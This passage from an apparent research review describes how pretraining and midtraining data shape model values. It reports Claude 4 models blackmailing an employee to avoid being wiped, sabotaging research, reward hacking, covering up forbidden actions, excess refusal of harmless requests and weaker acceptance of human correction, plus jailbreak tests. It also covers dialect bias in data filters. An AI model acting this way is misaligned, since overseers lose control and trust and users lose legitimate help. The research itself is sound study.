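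The persona view suggests why. A fall from 45% to 9% cuts the odds of a misaligned choice by a factor of about eight. In the earlier example of the three programmers, a single flawed answer changed the odds between two characters by a factor of ten, and fine-tuning uses thousands of answers. The comparison is rough, because a rate on a test isn't the same as the weight on a persona, but it shows how documents can greatly change a model's default behaviour and still have little influence compared with direct evidence about how the assistant acts.

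The results did not fit elasticity either, the idea that models tend to revert to what they learned in pretraining. Tice and colleagues trained the finished models on a further 728 million tokens of Python exercises and multiple-choice questions, and the models generally stayed where post-training had left them. If elasticity held, the unfiltered model should have drifted from 34% back towards 45%.

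### What two-choice questions can show

Random guessing scores 50% on this test, so the unfiltered base model's 45% was close to chance. That model also had the strongest tendency to pick an option because of its position. The researchers presented every question in both orders, which stops this tendency from favouring either answer but pulls the score towards 50%. Part of the gap between the unfiltered and filtered models may therefore reflect how well each handled the format. This doubt doesn't apply to the result for the late bad documents, because 74% is well above chance.

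The questions are easy for more capable models. GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned option less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. This confirms that the options are clear, but it also means that a low rate of misaligned answers may show only that a model recognises the approved answer. In several of the published examples, the aligned option ends by conceding a drawback ("even though this might reveal..."), while the misaligned one ends with a justification. A model trained on millions of documents about an AI accepting such drawbacks might recognise the aligned option by its wording.

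The unfiltered model is also a weak baseline. With the same system prompt, Olmo 3 7B made misaligned choices 13% of the time and OLMo 2 7B 8%, about as rarely as the post-trained models given good documents. These two models had much more pretraining and fuller post-training. The 25-point benefit may shrink in a model that would have done well without the added documents.

The safety examples in the post-training data, taken from Olmo 3, deal mainly with misuse, such as toxic content and requests for dangerous information. They contain little about an AI that seeks power or deceives its developers, so the effects of pretraining persisted on a subject that later training hardly touched. The models trained on text about well-behaved AI even got somewhat worse, with the midtraining version going from 6% to 14%. Tice and colleagues didn't test post-training aimed at these risks, nor any reinforcement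 learning, and their models were too small for long tasks in which an AI acts on its own. The error bars in their charts show variation between eight wordings of the prompt, not between training runs.

In a side experiment, fiction had much less effect than documents about the risks in the test. The fiction included public-domain novels such as *Huckleberry Finn*, rewritten to give the hero a steadfast AI companion. Fiction devotes many tokens to plot and scenery, but the targeted documents may have worked mainly because they closely resembled the test. Personality questionnaires also suggest that the effect was narrow. The documents about well-behaved AI hardly changed the models' scores on broad traits such as agreeableness, and post-training removed most of the differences in darker traits such as narcissism.

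### Stories and principles in Claude's training

Anthropic has used the same idea on its products. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail in a test where the model learns from a company's emails that an employee is about to wipe it and is having an affair. They concluded that post-training had mostly failed to cover such situations, rather than rewarding blackmail. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chat, with no examples of a model using tools. In their view, the model therefore responded to the unfamiliar setting as it had learned from its corpus that an AI would in a dramatic story.

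Part of their evidence is a related test in which the model can sabotage research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Safety training seems to have applied partly to the character named Claude, leaving the model's older expectations about AI in place.

To change those expectations, the researchers trained base models on synthetic documents before SFT. Some documents discussed the principles in Claude's constitution, and others were stories about AI systems that act on those principles. Training on a large set of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. None of the stories was about blackmail, and the models had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the scenario, so the result is better evidence of generalisation than the matching questions of Tice and colleagues. It also concerns actions in a simulated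 task instead of a choice between two letters.

It also conflicts with the poor results of fiction in the smaller models. Anthropic's stories describe the character's reasoning and emotions, and many show an AI setting boundaries or staying calm in a difficult conversation. Adding about 12,000 of them to other documents cut misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. These models were also larger. Kutasov and colleagues don't know which features of the stories matter, and think any stories about a kind and ethical AI might work.

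The benefit of adding such documents doesn't prove that science fiction caused the blackmail. The researchers call science fiction the most likely source, but they didn't remove any fiction from the corpus and retrain the model. Good examples could fill a gap in the model's expectations even if fiction hadn't caused the blackmail.

The benefit persisted through reinforcement learning on tasks that rewarded harmless behaviour. Those rewards favoured the same conduct as the documents, so this tested whether the effect lasts when later training supports it. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect the method to stop a model from learning to cheat when training rewards cheating.

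Their most efficient data was ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resists temptations much like those in the test. This reduced the average rate of misbehaviour in three scenarios only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also included reasoning about ethics, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set brought it to about 1%. They got equally good results with three million tokens of conversations in which a *user* faces the dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader audit than those trained on scenarios resembling the test. Teaching the reasons for good conduct evidently mattered more than closely matching the test situation.

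### When later examples disagree

If added documents mainly set a default, they should matter most when post-training leaves a question open. Anthropic's work on model spec midtraining supports this. Chloe Li and colleagues trained models on documents about different specifications of intended behaviour, then gave them identical fine-tuning. The models could end up with different values depending on which specification their documents discussed.

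Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested what happens when the later training data is less favorable. They invented a world where an AI clerk assigns trading crews to voyages. The clerk can either follow a charter, under which crews are chosen for skill and fairness regardless of price, or hire the cheapest crew. They midtrained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion weights, on 190 million tokens about one kind of clerk or the other. They then trained both versions on the same 8,192 examples, in which the right crew under the charter was always the cheapest one.

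When following the charter later meant not choosing the cheapest crew, the model with charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, and the model with profit documents chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. The examples had fit both motives, and midtraining determined which one each model tended to follow. The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with cases that favoured the opposite motive. Charter-following fell from 90% to 13%, and profit-seeking in the other model fell from 92% to 46%. More midtraining didn't remove this sensitivity in any of the three models they tested.

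The charter had seven clauses, but the fine-tuning examples illustrated only five. Even when every example favoured the charter, the model trained on charter documents applied the other two clauses just 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model trained without those documents. In a smaller Gemma model the figures were 37% and 26%. The benefit shrank when the researchers replaced the documents' demonstrations of those two clauses with descriptions, which gives less reason to hope that documents can teach conduct nobody can demonstrate.

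These results may exaggerate how easily a few examples can override a familiar value such as honesty or kindness, because the rest of the corpus strongly supports those values and has no support for an invented charter. Most of the results also rest on a single run each. But real post-training data is large and mixed, and probably at least 2% of its examples conflict with the developer's principles.

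The effect of training on documents also faded for a more familiar value, concern for animals. *Alignment midtraining for animals* compared two ways of teaching this value to the version of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta had already trained as an assistant. One model trained on about 2,500 documents and the other on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. The paper reports that the first model scored 77% and the second 40% on a test of 26 open questions graded by a language model. After 2,500 ordinary fine-tuning examples, the scores were 48% and 42%, and after 5,000, both were about 52%.

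The documents had an advantage in the comparison because they supplied 27 times as many relevant tokens. The gap also closed partly because the second model improved, for reasons that are unclear. The researchers suggest that their effect faded, unlike that of Tice and colleagues, because their own training began with a model that was already an assistant. That can't be the whole explanation, since SFT also greatly reduced the effect in a separate experiment that began with a base model. Reinforcement learning with an automated grader did not greatly reduce it. Some of the benefit lasted, as models trained on the animal documents remained more compassionate towards people than models trained on documents about urban density.

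That separate experiment includes a good test of Turner's mechanism. Some documents only praised attention to animal welfare, while others claimed that AI systems trained to be helpful, harmless and honest naturally develop empathy for animals. The claims about what AI systems are like made the model noticeably more compassionate than the claims about what is good, as one would expect if the model is inferring how its own character behaves.

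Results from other companies are similarly mixed. Baines and colleagues cite a June 2026 study by Callum McDougall, Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind as evidence that synthetic documents meant to instil positive traits can implant knowledge that affects behaviour. They also report a March 2026 finding by Tomek Korbak and colleagues at OpenAI that the effects of midtraining tended to disappear when models were trained to reason, with no clear improvement on realistic tasks. Reasoning training, now standard for leading models, is one of the steps that Tice and colleagues left out.

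### Agreeing with a principle and acting on it

Documents seem to change what a model says more reliably than what it does. Baines and colleagues trained two charter models that talked much alike, though one followed the charter 90% of the time and the other 13%. Both knew the clauses and said they preferred rules to profit at about the same rate. In another experiment, the researchers replaced SFT with reinforcement learning, and the charter model often reasoned in the charter's terms, sometimes quoting it word for word, before hiring the cheapest crew anyway.

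In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found the same split in a case that matters more for safety. They added midtraining documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable, aiming to stop a model that later learned to cheat from concluding that it was a bad character. The models described cheating favourably, but they still became strongly misaligned after reinforcement learning taught them to cheat. Inoculation prompting prevented this misalignment.

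This conflicts with the earlier result from Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, in which documents that broke the link between cheating and bad character removed the broader misalignment. Jose and Stastny limit their conclusion to the scales they tested, so the amount of data may explain the difference. They propose that documents can create a new association but do not easily override one that the corpus has already established. That would explain why an invented charter was easy to teach when there were no contrary examples, and why documents that approved of cheating could not undo what a large corpus implies about people who cheat.

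Anthropic's models show a milder version of this gap. Kutasov and colleagues found that models trained on the constitution answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. The gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained with these methods. Such a model has learned facts about a character called Claude but does not fully apply them to itself.

In December 2026, Lindsey, who is on another team at the company, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He gives no figures, and he is describing all alignment training, not just training on documents. Kutasov and colleagues do give figures, which show real improvement on tests unlike the training data. Both can be true, since a fall in blackmail from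 65% to 19% is a large gain but still leaves blackmail in nearly one trial in five. Lindsey also lists recent misconduct by Claude and other systems, including cyber exploits against real people and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. He gives this as a reason to find out how training shapes a model's conduct before developers rely on it.

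## Pretraining on text marked with human judgments

A developer can keep every document in a corpus and mark how people would judge it, instead of filtering out some text or upsampling other text. The model then sees an insult together with a sign that it is an insult. If the attitudes a model expresses depend on how often they appear in a given context, the mark can affect them because it is part of that context.

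In the earlier filtering example, deleting most of the documents that express an attitude, along with some of the others, cut the attitude's share from 20% to about 2.7%. If the developer labels the same documents "bad" instead of deleting them, and labels the rest "good", a model that has learned the labels should express the attitude about 2.7% of the time after a "good" label and about 69% of the time after a "bad" one. The model also trains on the documents that the filter would have deleted, including the harmless ones.

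### Good and bad segments

Researchers had already used such labels to control generated text. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) compared them with other ways of building judgments into pretraining. They chose three aims and had software score every sentence or line of code.

| Aim | Training text | What lowers the score |
|---|---|---|
| No offensive language | 1.95 million documents from the Pile | Probability of toxicity, according to a classifier |
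| No personal data | 1.95 million documents from the Pile | Names, addresses, phone numbers and similar items per character |
| Tidy Python code | 1.5 million Python files | Breaches of the PEP 8 style guide per character |

The human preferences in the title therefore enter only indirectly, through the people who rated the classifier's training examples or wrote the style guide.

Their main method, conditional training, puts a control token before each segment. Let R(xᵢ) be the score of segment i and t a threshold. The control token cᵢ is "good" if R(xᵢ) is at least t and "bad" otherwise. Training then maximises

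$$\log \pi(c_1,x_1,c_2,x_2,\ldots,c_n,x_n)$$

This is the ordinary pretraining objective applied to a text with labels in it. A forum post might look like this to the model:

| Control token | Segment |
|---|---|
| Good | Thanks for posting photos of the shed. |
| Bad | Only an idiot would put the door there. |
| Good | The roof needs a steeper slope. |

To get inoffensive text from the finished model, the researchers start it with the "good" token.

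They compared this with four alternatives. Filtering drops documents with a low average score and repeats the rest to fill the token budget. Unlikelihood training keeps the low-scoring segments but lowers the probability of each token in them. Reward-weighted regression gives every segment a weight that grows with its score:

$$\sum_i \exp\!\left(\frac{R(x_i)}{\beta}\right)\log \pi(x_i\mid x_{<i})$$

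Here x₍<ᵢ₎ is the segments before xᵢ, and β sets how strongly the score affects the weight. Advantage-weighted regression bases the weight on the segment's score minus the score the model predicted.

The factor exp(R/β) also appears in the formula for tuning with a KL penalty. With unlimited data, reward-weighted regression would therefore give each segment the same probability as ordinary pretraining followed by ideal tuning with that reward. Conditional training instead teaches the model two distributions and lets the user choose between them.

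### What the labels achieved

Korbak and colleagues trained a model with each objective on 3.32 billion tokens, using the architecture of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million weights). They sampled 4,096 texts from each model. The average toxicity score was 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 after conditional training, a thirteenfold reduction.

To measure any loss of ability, they compared each model's predictions with those of GPT-3, then a much stronger model. Conditional training was the only method that no alternative beat on both content and ability in any of the three tasks. It did slightly better than ordinary pretraining on a test of predicting a passage's last word. Filtering reduced unwanted content about as well, and did better on code style, but it reduced ability the most in the personal data and code tasks. Unlikelihood training greatly reduced toxicity but only slightly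 reduced the other two problems. The two weighted losses achieved little on any task, despite their theoretical link to KL-penalised tuning. Conditional training was less successful for programming ability, where only filtering matched ordinary pretraining.

The researchers also had another language model search for prompts that would provoke bad output, over ten rounds. On toxicity and personal data, the conditionally trained models' scores stayed up to ten times lower than those of the ordinary models. But all the models' scores kept rising without levelling off, as we would expect if labels change what a model writes by default but leave it able to produce bad output.

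### Labels throughout or only at the end

The most important comparison for the role of pretraining is with ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning. Korbak and colleagues trained models normally for the first half or nine tenths of the tokens and used the scores only for the rest. In the personal data task, the model trained with labels throughout produced 1.3 items per thousand characters, compared with 1.8 for the best model that used the scores for the second half and 2.3 for the best that used them for the last tenth. The fine-tuned model did as badly after one round of adversarial prompts as the model trained with labels throughout did after ten.

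Korbak and colleagues conclude that it is better for a model to learn good behaviour from the start than to learn bad behaviour and then unlearn it. Their experiment doesn't quite show this, because the models that started training on scored text earlier also saw more of it, and some of the benefit could come from the extra text instead of the timing. The fine-tuning they used for comparison was also weaker than today's post-training. They tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty but left it out because it did worse than supervised fine-tuning in their experiments, and none of their models was an assistant.

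Later work has filled some of these gaps. Studies since 2025 have used models 14 to 24 times as large and trained them to hold conversations. Google got good results on toxicity by adding control tokens to only a fraction of PaLM 2's pretraining data, so a developer doesn't have to label all the data.

### Rewriting, refusals and harm tags

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion weights using labels and several other measures. They scored web pages for harm and had a Llama model rewrite the moderately harmful ones in 12 formats, such as podcasts and classroom lessons, producing more than 100 billion tokens. One page about a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Minnesota became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what the picture shows and why the lynching happened.

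The researchers turned the most harmful pages into dialogues in which someone makes a harmful request and the other speaker declines and explains why. They then rewrote these dialogues as educational articles on the same moral points. Finally, they inserted copies of a warning tag at random positions in harmful text, amounting to 5% of its length, and left safe text untagged. When the finished model writes, a search procedure compares several possible continuations and discards the half most likely to lead to the tag.

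The table shows the share of harmful requests that succeeded after the models had ordinary safety training and then harmless fine-tuning on school mathematics, which tends to weaken safety training. Each row from the third onwards adds one measure to the row above.

| Pretraining data | Successful harmful requests |
|---|---|
| All web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten pages | 33.6% |
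| Plus refusals | 25.1% |
| Plus moral education | 20.0% |
| Plus warning tags and guided search | about 8% |

Maini and colleagues credit moral education with the largest gain, but its 5.1 points were the smallest gain from the four additions. It might have looked larger had they added moral education first. The tags brought the largest gain, though part of it came from the search procedure, which changes how the model generates text, not what it has learned. When the researchers added tags only during fine-tuning, after ordinary pretraining, about 30% of requests succeeded, compared with 8% for the model that had tags from pretraining. This comparison overstates the benefit of early tags, because the 8% model had also trained on the rewritten pages, refusals and articles.

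Before the mathematics training, all versions refused nearly every harmful request. A developer who tested them at that point would have concluded that the pretraining data made no difference.

In later experiments for *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, the released model, SafeLM, refused 33.2% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous. The figure fell to 17.3% when the researchers gave SafeLM's base model their own post-training, so SafeLM's original post-training caused much of the excess caution. SafeLM was also vulnerable to harmful requests phrased as educational material. The researchers suspect that rewriting harmful pages as lessons taught the model to treat such requests as legitimate, but they haven't tested this.

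A label's position affects how the model can use it. Korbak and colleagues put control tokens before the text, so a prompt can include one to elicit a certain kind of text. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li and colleagues put a "safe" or "unsafe" label after each segment and ended the document after an unsafe one. They kept these labels in the SFT responses, so the model learns to assess what it has just written and to stop if it labels the text unsafe.

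### When to begin

Sam and colleagues asked when during pretraining such measures should start. They used the data from *Safety Pretraining* and varied when they introduced the rewritten pages, refusals and, in some versions, tags. They added this material from the start of pretraining, after 20% of it, after 60%, or never. Until they added it, each model trained only on safe text.

The best starting point depended on how the finished model generated text. With ordinary sampling, starting after 20% or 60% gave the safest base models and assistants, and starting after about 20% gave the assistants that best withstood fine-tuning on mathematics. With the search that avoids the warning tag, starting from the beginning was best on all of these tests. The researchers suggest that the search depends on the model reliably associating the tag with harmful text, which takes a long time to learn. In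 support of this, simple classifiers separated safe from harmful text most accurately when they used the internal activity of models that had seen tags from the beginning.

That explanation doesn't cover every result. When attackers used an automated method to find strings of characters that stop a model from refusing, the models that used the search held up best if the measures had started after 20% or 60%. With ordinary sampling, the starting point made no clear difference to how well the models resisted these attacks.

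Starting early did not reduce general ability. The model with the measures from the start averaged 37.2% on seven tests, compared with 36.1% without them, and scored about twice as high on trivia questions. An early start also meant more safety data in total, which Sam and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. They point out that safety didn't rise steadily with the amount of it, so timing itself seems to matter. But an experiment with equal amounts of safety data would be more convincing.

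### An assistant that comments on its corpus

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, from August 2026, replaces the one-word label with a moral comment. The researchers drew 500 billion tokens from the Olmo 3 pretraining mix and used Maini and colleagues' classifier to find harmful documents, which made up 5.5% of the tokens. They added an equal quantity of harmless text, which brought the set to about 51 million documents, a tenth of the total.

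For each of these documents, a Qwen model wrote a short first-person reflection. The model followed a constitution of 35 articles on subjects such as honesty, privacy and power, and cited the relevant ones. The researchers inserted the reflection at a random point in the document, after the same marker that later opens the assistant's turn in a chat. They also kept the reflection from affecting how the model being trained processes the rest of the document. The reflections average 53 tokens and make up about 0.55% of the training text. Writing them took about 13,000 hours of processor time, roughly twice as much as pretraining one of the larger models.

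The researchers trained five versions of a model with 3 billion weights:

- one on the ordinary text;
- one without the harmful documents;
- one with reflections from the start;
- one with reflections only in midtraining;
- one with reflections in both.

One version had reflections only from the start and another had them only in midtraining, but both learned from exactly the same reflections, which avoids the problem of quantity in the two earlier studies. All five versions then went through SFT on the same 300,000 conversations, with answers in the style of the reflections.

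Each question in one test describes a situation and four possible actions, only one of which fits the constitution. In one question, a town wants more households to compost their food scraps. The right answer is to publish the real savings and let people decide, and the wrong ones include shaming residents by comparing them with their neighbours. The model trained with reflections from the start chose correctly 66.7% of the time, compared with 55.2% for the ordinary model and 25% for guessing.

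#### Situations absent from post-training

A harder test uses moral dilemmas that neither the reflections nor the SFT data targeted. In one, an AI discovers that someone has fabricated trial results for a life-saving drug, and must choose between reporting this and hiding it to keep the drug available. The researchers counted how often each model preferred the risky option, such as deception or seeking power. They also trained a set of smaller models, with 1.7 billion weights, on 100 billion tokens. The table shows by how many percentage points the models with reflections from the start did better.

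| Test and comparison | Smaller models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Hard constitution questions, against no reflections | 6 | 18 |
| Hard constitution questions, against late reflections | 7 | 14 |
| Moral dilemmas, against no reflections | 2 | 18 |
| Moral dilemmas, against late reflections | 4 | 19 |

The growth is encouraging, but the larger models differed in both size and amount of training, and two points are too few to establish a trend. The error bars cover variation between questions but not between training runs. The models were also too small to discuss such dilemmas freely, so the researchers checked which answer each model assigned a higher probability to, which doesn't measure how the model would act.

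The one important exception was dilemmas about accepting correction from humans, where the ordinary model made the fewest risky choices. This may be because a model with firmer values is less willing to let others change them, but the researchers don't test any explanation. The result is a reason not to assume that good values make a model willing to be corrected.

A second experiment tested whether a model would express values it could only have learned in pretraining. The researchers removed every SFT example that cited a particular article of the constitution, trained the models on the rest, and asked questions to which the article applied. Across five articles, the model with reflections from the start still cited the missing article 21% as often as it did after full SFT. The ordinary model never cited it, since it had no way of knowing the article existed. Citing a rule is weaker evidence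 of a value than acting on it, but the experiment shows that something a model learned only in pretraining can appear in an assistant's answers.

The late reflections had almost no effect on the dilemmas. In Tice and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, documents about well-behaved AI worked about as well at the end of pretraining as throughout. Those documents described scenarios close to those in the test, while the reflections commented on web pages on other topics. Perhaps a model can learn late in pretraining what to do in a familiar situation, but needs longer to learn principles it can apply to new ones.

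### What readers questioned

In a blog post with early results from the smaller models, the researchers had reported that reflections from the start reduced successful attacks by 63%, to 1.7%, and that late reflections did less well. In the comments on *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, one reader asked for error bars and pointed out that the advantage over late reflections came mainly from one of the five tests. On that test the ordinary model already scored 0%, and the late reflections had apparently made it worse. The researchers added error bars and agreed that the tests were too easy.

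The full paper's results supported the reader's doubt. In its tests with eight kinds of attack, late reflections prevented successful attacks at least as well as early ones. The remaining evidence for starting early comes from the constitution questions and the dilemmas.

The same reader wondered whether filtering had failed to help only because the filter was poor. An audit in the full paper gives some support for this. Claude Opus 4.6 re-examined 975 documents that the classifier had put in its most harmful category. It judged 61% of them harmless and agreed with the classifier's rating for only 2.7%. The filter therefore removed a lot of harmless text, but the audit didn't measure how much harmful text it missed.

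The model that writes the reflections might limit how good the trained model can become. The researchers found no loss of general ability, which is unsurprising because reflections make up so little of the text. They have not tested whether the trained model can be safer than the model that wrote the reflections.

### Labels as context

The ordinary model and the model with early reflections trained on the same web pages in the same order, so each attitude in those pages appeared equally often in both models' training. Yet the finished assistants made different choices. How often an attitude appears in the corpus can't explain this difference without also considering the text around it.

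Tests on the smaller models help show which part of the surrounding text matters. When the researchers replaced the reflections with neutral summaries, the model scored about as well as the ordinary one on the constitution questions, so extra well-written text was not enough. Reflections in the third person did no better, although they contained similar moral judgments. The persona view predicts this, because only a comment in the assistant's own voice is evidence about the assistant. The model also gained little when it trained on the reflections without the harmful documents, so it apparently has to learn the bad text and the objection together. All these differences are small, since the smaller models' scores ranged only from 26% to 37%, not far above chance.

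One can reasonably read these results as evidence that the corpus sets a model's values. The labels and reflections are pretraining data, and changing them changed the assistant while post-training stayed the same. Varying the share of safety examples in SFT between 0% and 60% also made little difference to results on the constitution questions or the dilemmas. But it doesn't follow that attitudes common in the text become common in the model's answers. Ordinary writing contains judgments too, as when a newspaper quotes a slur to condemn it, or forum users argue with an abusive post. Counting the documents that express an attitude misses these judgments, so the count may be a poor guide to what a model learns from those documents.

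Post-training also plays a large role in these results. At the end of pretraining, the model with early reflections made risky choices only 2.8 points less often than the ordinary model. After SFT the gap was 18.2 points. Most of the benefit on the dilemmas disappeared when the SFT answers were not in the style of the reflections. The researchers say post-training has to attach the assistant to the character that pretraining has prepared, which they call persona binding. In the blog post, changing only the marker that opens the assistant's turn had removed the benefit against attacks. In the larger models the marker mattered little and the style of the answers mattered more, so it isn't yet clear what the binding depends on.

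Further training on 60,000 chemistry examples weakened the values of all five models, although those with early reflections stayed ahead. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples restored most of what the models had lost. Refusals were more fragile, and reflections gave them no clear protection. The share of direct harmful requests that succeeded rose from about 2% before the chemistry training to between 20% and 60% afterwards, depending on the model.

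Developers now do much more than this after pretraining. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, for example, describes putting a copy of the base model through its own SFT and reinforcement learning for safety, then training the final model to imitate both this copy and a more capable one. Nobody has yet tested whether values from labelled pretraining survive reinforcement learning, which at some companies uses about as much computing power as pretraining.

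## What happens to minority views

Suppose that 70% of the texts on some question take one side and 30% take the other, and that a base model has learned this split exactly. Its answers may still not divide 70/30, because whoever runs the model can adjust how it draws an answer from its probabilities. The usual setting is the temperature, T. If one answer has probability p and the only alternative has probability 1 − p, the model gives the first answer with probability

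$$p_T=\frac{p^{1/T}}{p^{1/T}+(1-p)^{1/T}}$$

| Setting | Majority view | Minority view |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 70% | 30% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 84% | 16% |
| Always the likeliest answer | 100% | 0% |

In the last row, the model never outputs the minority view, although it still gives that view a probability of 30%. Raising the sampling temperature makes the view appear again. This doesn't work if a filter removed the view from the corpus or if post-training changed the probabilities themselves.

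### Text that filters remove

The best-documented case is the list of obscene words used to filter C4. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge et al., 2021) compared C4 with an unfiltered version, using a classifier to estimate each document's dialect. The list had removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% in White-aligned English. Much of the removed text was not obscene. Of 100,000 removed documents sorted by subject, only 31% fell into largely sexual groups, and other groups covered medicine, science and law.

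Removing 42% of one kind of document and about 6% of the rest multiplies that kind's odds by 0.58/0.94, or about 0.62, according to the filtering formula. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) reports shares consistent with this: African American Language made up 0.11% of documents without the word list and 0.07% with it. The list made the dialect's underrepresentation worse, but even without the list, only about one document in 900 was in the dialect.

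Deas and colleagues examined 12 corpora and found that African American Language made up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents. In FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only highly educational pages, the share was 0.0009%. Most of the 16 filters they tested were more likely to keep text in White Mainstream English than text in African American Language. The true shares are probably lower, because native speakers found no features of the dialect in most of the documents they checked. Many of those documents were lists of search terms or artists' names. More than a quarter of the real examples in C4 may be unsuitable for a model to imitate and may reinforce stereotypes.

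Quality filters also favor some social groups' writing over others'. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter for OpenAI's GPT-3 and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. Articles from larger schools in wealthier, better educated and more urban areas scored higher. Among opinion pieces, writing in the first or second person lowered the score by about five percentage points, while writing about Donald Trump and the presidential election raised it by 35 points compared with writing about food. The scores didn't track literary awards or the factual reliability of news sources, so they are a poor measure of literary quality or accuracy.

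A related problem arises when researchers try to make a trained model less toxic. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) applied several methods to GPT-2 and measured perplexity, which rises as a model predicts text less well. With one method, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and 4.3 on harmless tweets that mention minority identities. They trace this to the human toxicity labels the methods rely on. Raters who don't know African American English often mistake it for abuse, and many abusive comments mention minorities because the comments target them. Toxicity filters for pretraining data learn from the same kind of labels.

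Later audits suggest that the problem has continued. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveyed 55 technical reports and tested the filters they describe. Filters that reduced harmful content also reduced the representation of groups vulnerable to discrimination. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested four pretraining filters on sentences from Common Crawl, the public web archive behind most corpora. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, C4's word list caught 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. A list of slurs showed the opposite pattern, catching 3.5% and 5.7% respectively, so the effect depends on the words a filter looks for.

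Two annotators read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of the text that the filters flagged. That figure may overstate how often filters are wrong, because the researchers chose many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed.

All these audits count dialects and mentions of identities, not opinions. People who share a dialect disagree about politics, and a view stays in the data after one group's writing is removed if enough other people express it. The loss matters most for views that come mainly from within a group, such as how its members see their own treatment. For those views, the filter can leave a model with more text about the group than by it. Coverage also varies by region. *FineWeb-CLaR* (2026), an audit of a large web corpus, found some text on every cultural topic for every region it examined, but more than 100 times as much for some regions as for others.

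### From a range of opinion to one answer

Researchers can use opinion surveys to compare a model's spread of answers with a population's. In 2023 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA, a test based on the Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans, and found that models' answers leaned towards those of particular demographic groups. A year later Taylor Sorensen and colleagues reported that models match the spread of human opinion less closely after alignment training than before.

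The narrowing can be extreme. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. In 200 separate calls, it answered A every time. When they swapped the percentages, its answer moved to B, so the instruction had an effect. When they asked it to describe the distribution in a single call, it gave 70/30.

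Raising the sampling temperature can't restore the minority answer's share. On some targets, the log-probability gap between the two most likely answers was 14 nats. Getting back to a 70/30 split would take a temperature of 14/ln(0.7/0.3), or about 17, but OpenAI allows a maximum of 2. At a temperature of 2, the minority answer would appear about once in 1,100 calls.

To find out where the problem comes from, Jang and colleagues compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions on five target distributions. They measured the total variation distance between the target p and the model's answers q:

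$$D(p,q)=\tfrac12\sum_i |p_i-q_i|$$

A model that always gives the majority answer to a 70/30 target scores 0.30.

| Model | 70/30 target, base | 70/30 target, tuned | Five targets, base | Five targets, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.54 |

The average distance rose in all three families, although Llama improved on this target. In OLMo 2 it rose at every stage, from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after SFT, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. Extra training alone doesn't explain the increase, because a version of Qwen2.5 trained on trillions more tokens, mostly code, did slightly better than the ordinary base model.

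Producing random answers on request is an unusual task that people are also bad at. A model could fail at it and still express a range of opinions in ordinary conversation. The results are better evidence that post-training concentrates probability on one answer than that any particular opinion has disappeared.

### Why post-training narrows the range

Under the KL formula, a small imbalance among raters can become a large one in the model. Reward models usually convert the share of raters who prefer an answer into a difference in reward. If 55% prefer the majority view, the difference is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. With a β of 0.05, this adds 4 nats to the model's log-odds, so a 70/30 split in favor of the majority view becomes roughly 99/1, and the view that 45% of the raters preferred almost disappears.

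Raters may also favour common answers simply because they are familiar. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence from Zhang and colleagues that annotators tend to prefer responses to which base models give a higher probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. Suppose that the reward is an answer's merit, u, plus a bonus for typicality, λ log π₀. Substituting this into the KL formula gives

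$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)^{\,1+\lambda/\beta}\exp\!\left(\frac{u(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The exponent has the same effect as lowering the temperature to 1/(1 + λ/β). If λ equals β, the temperature is 0.5, and a 70/30 split between two views of equal merit becomes 84/16. Collecting more preference data doesn't help, because an accurate reward model also learns the raters' bias.

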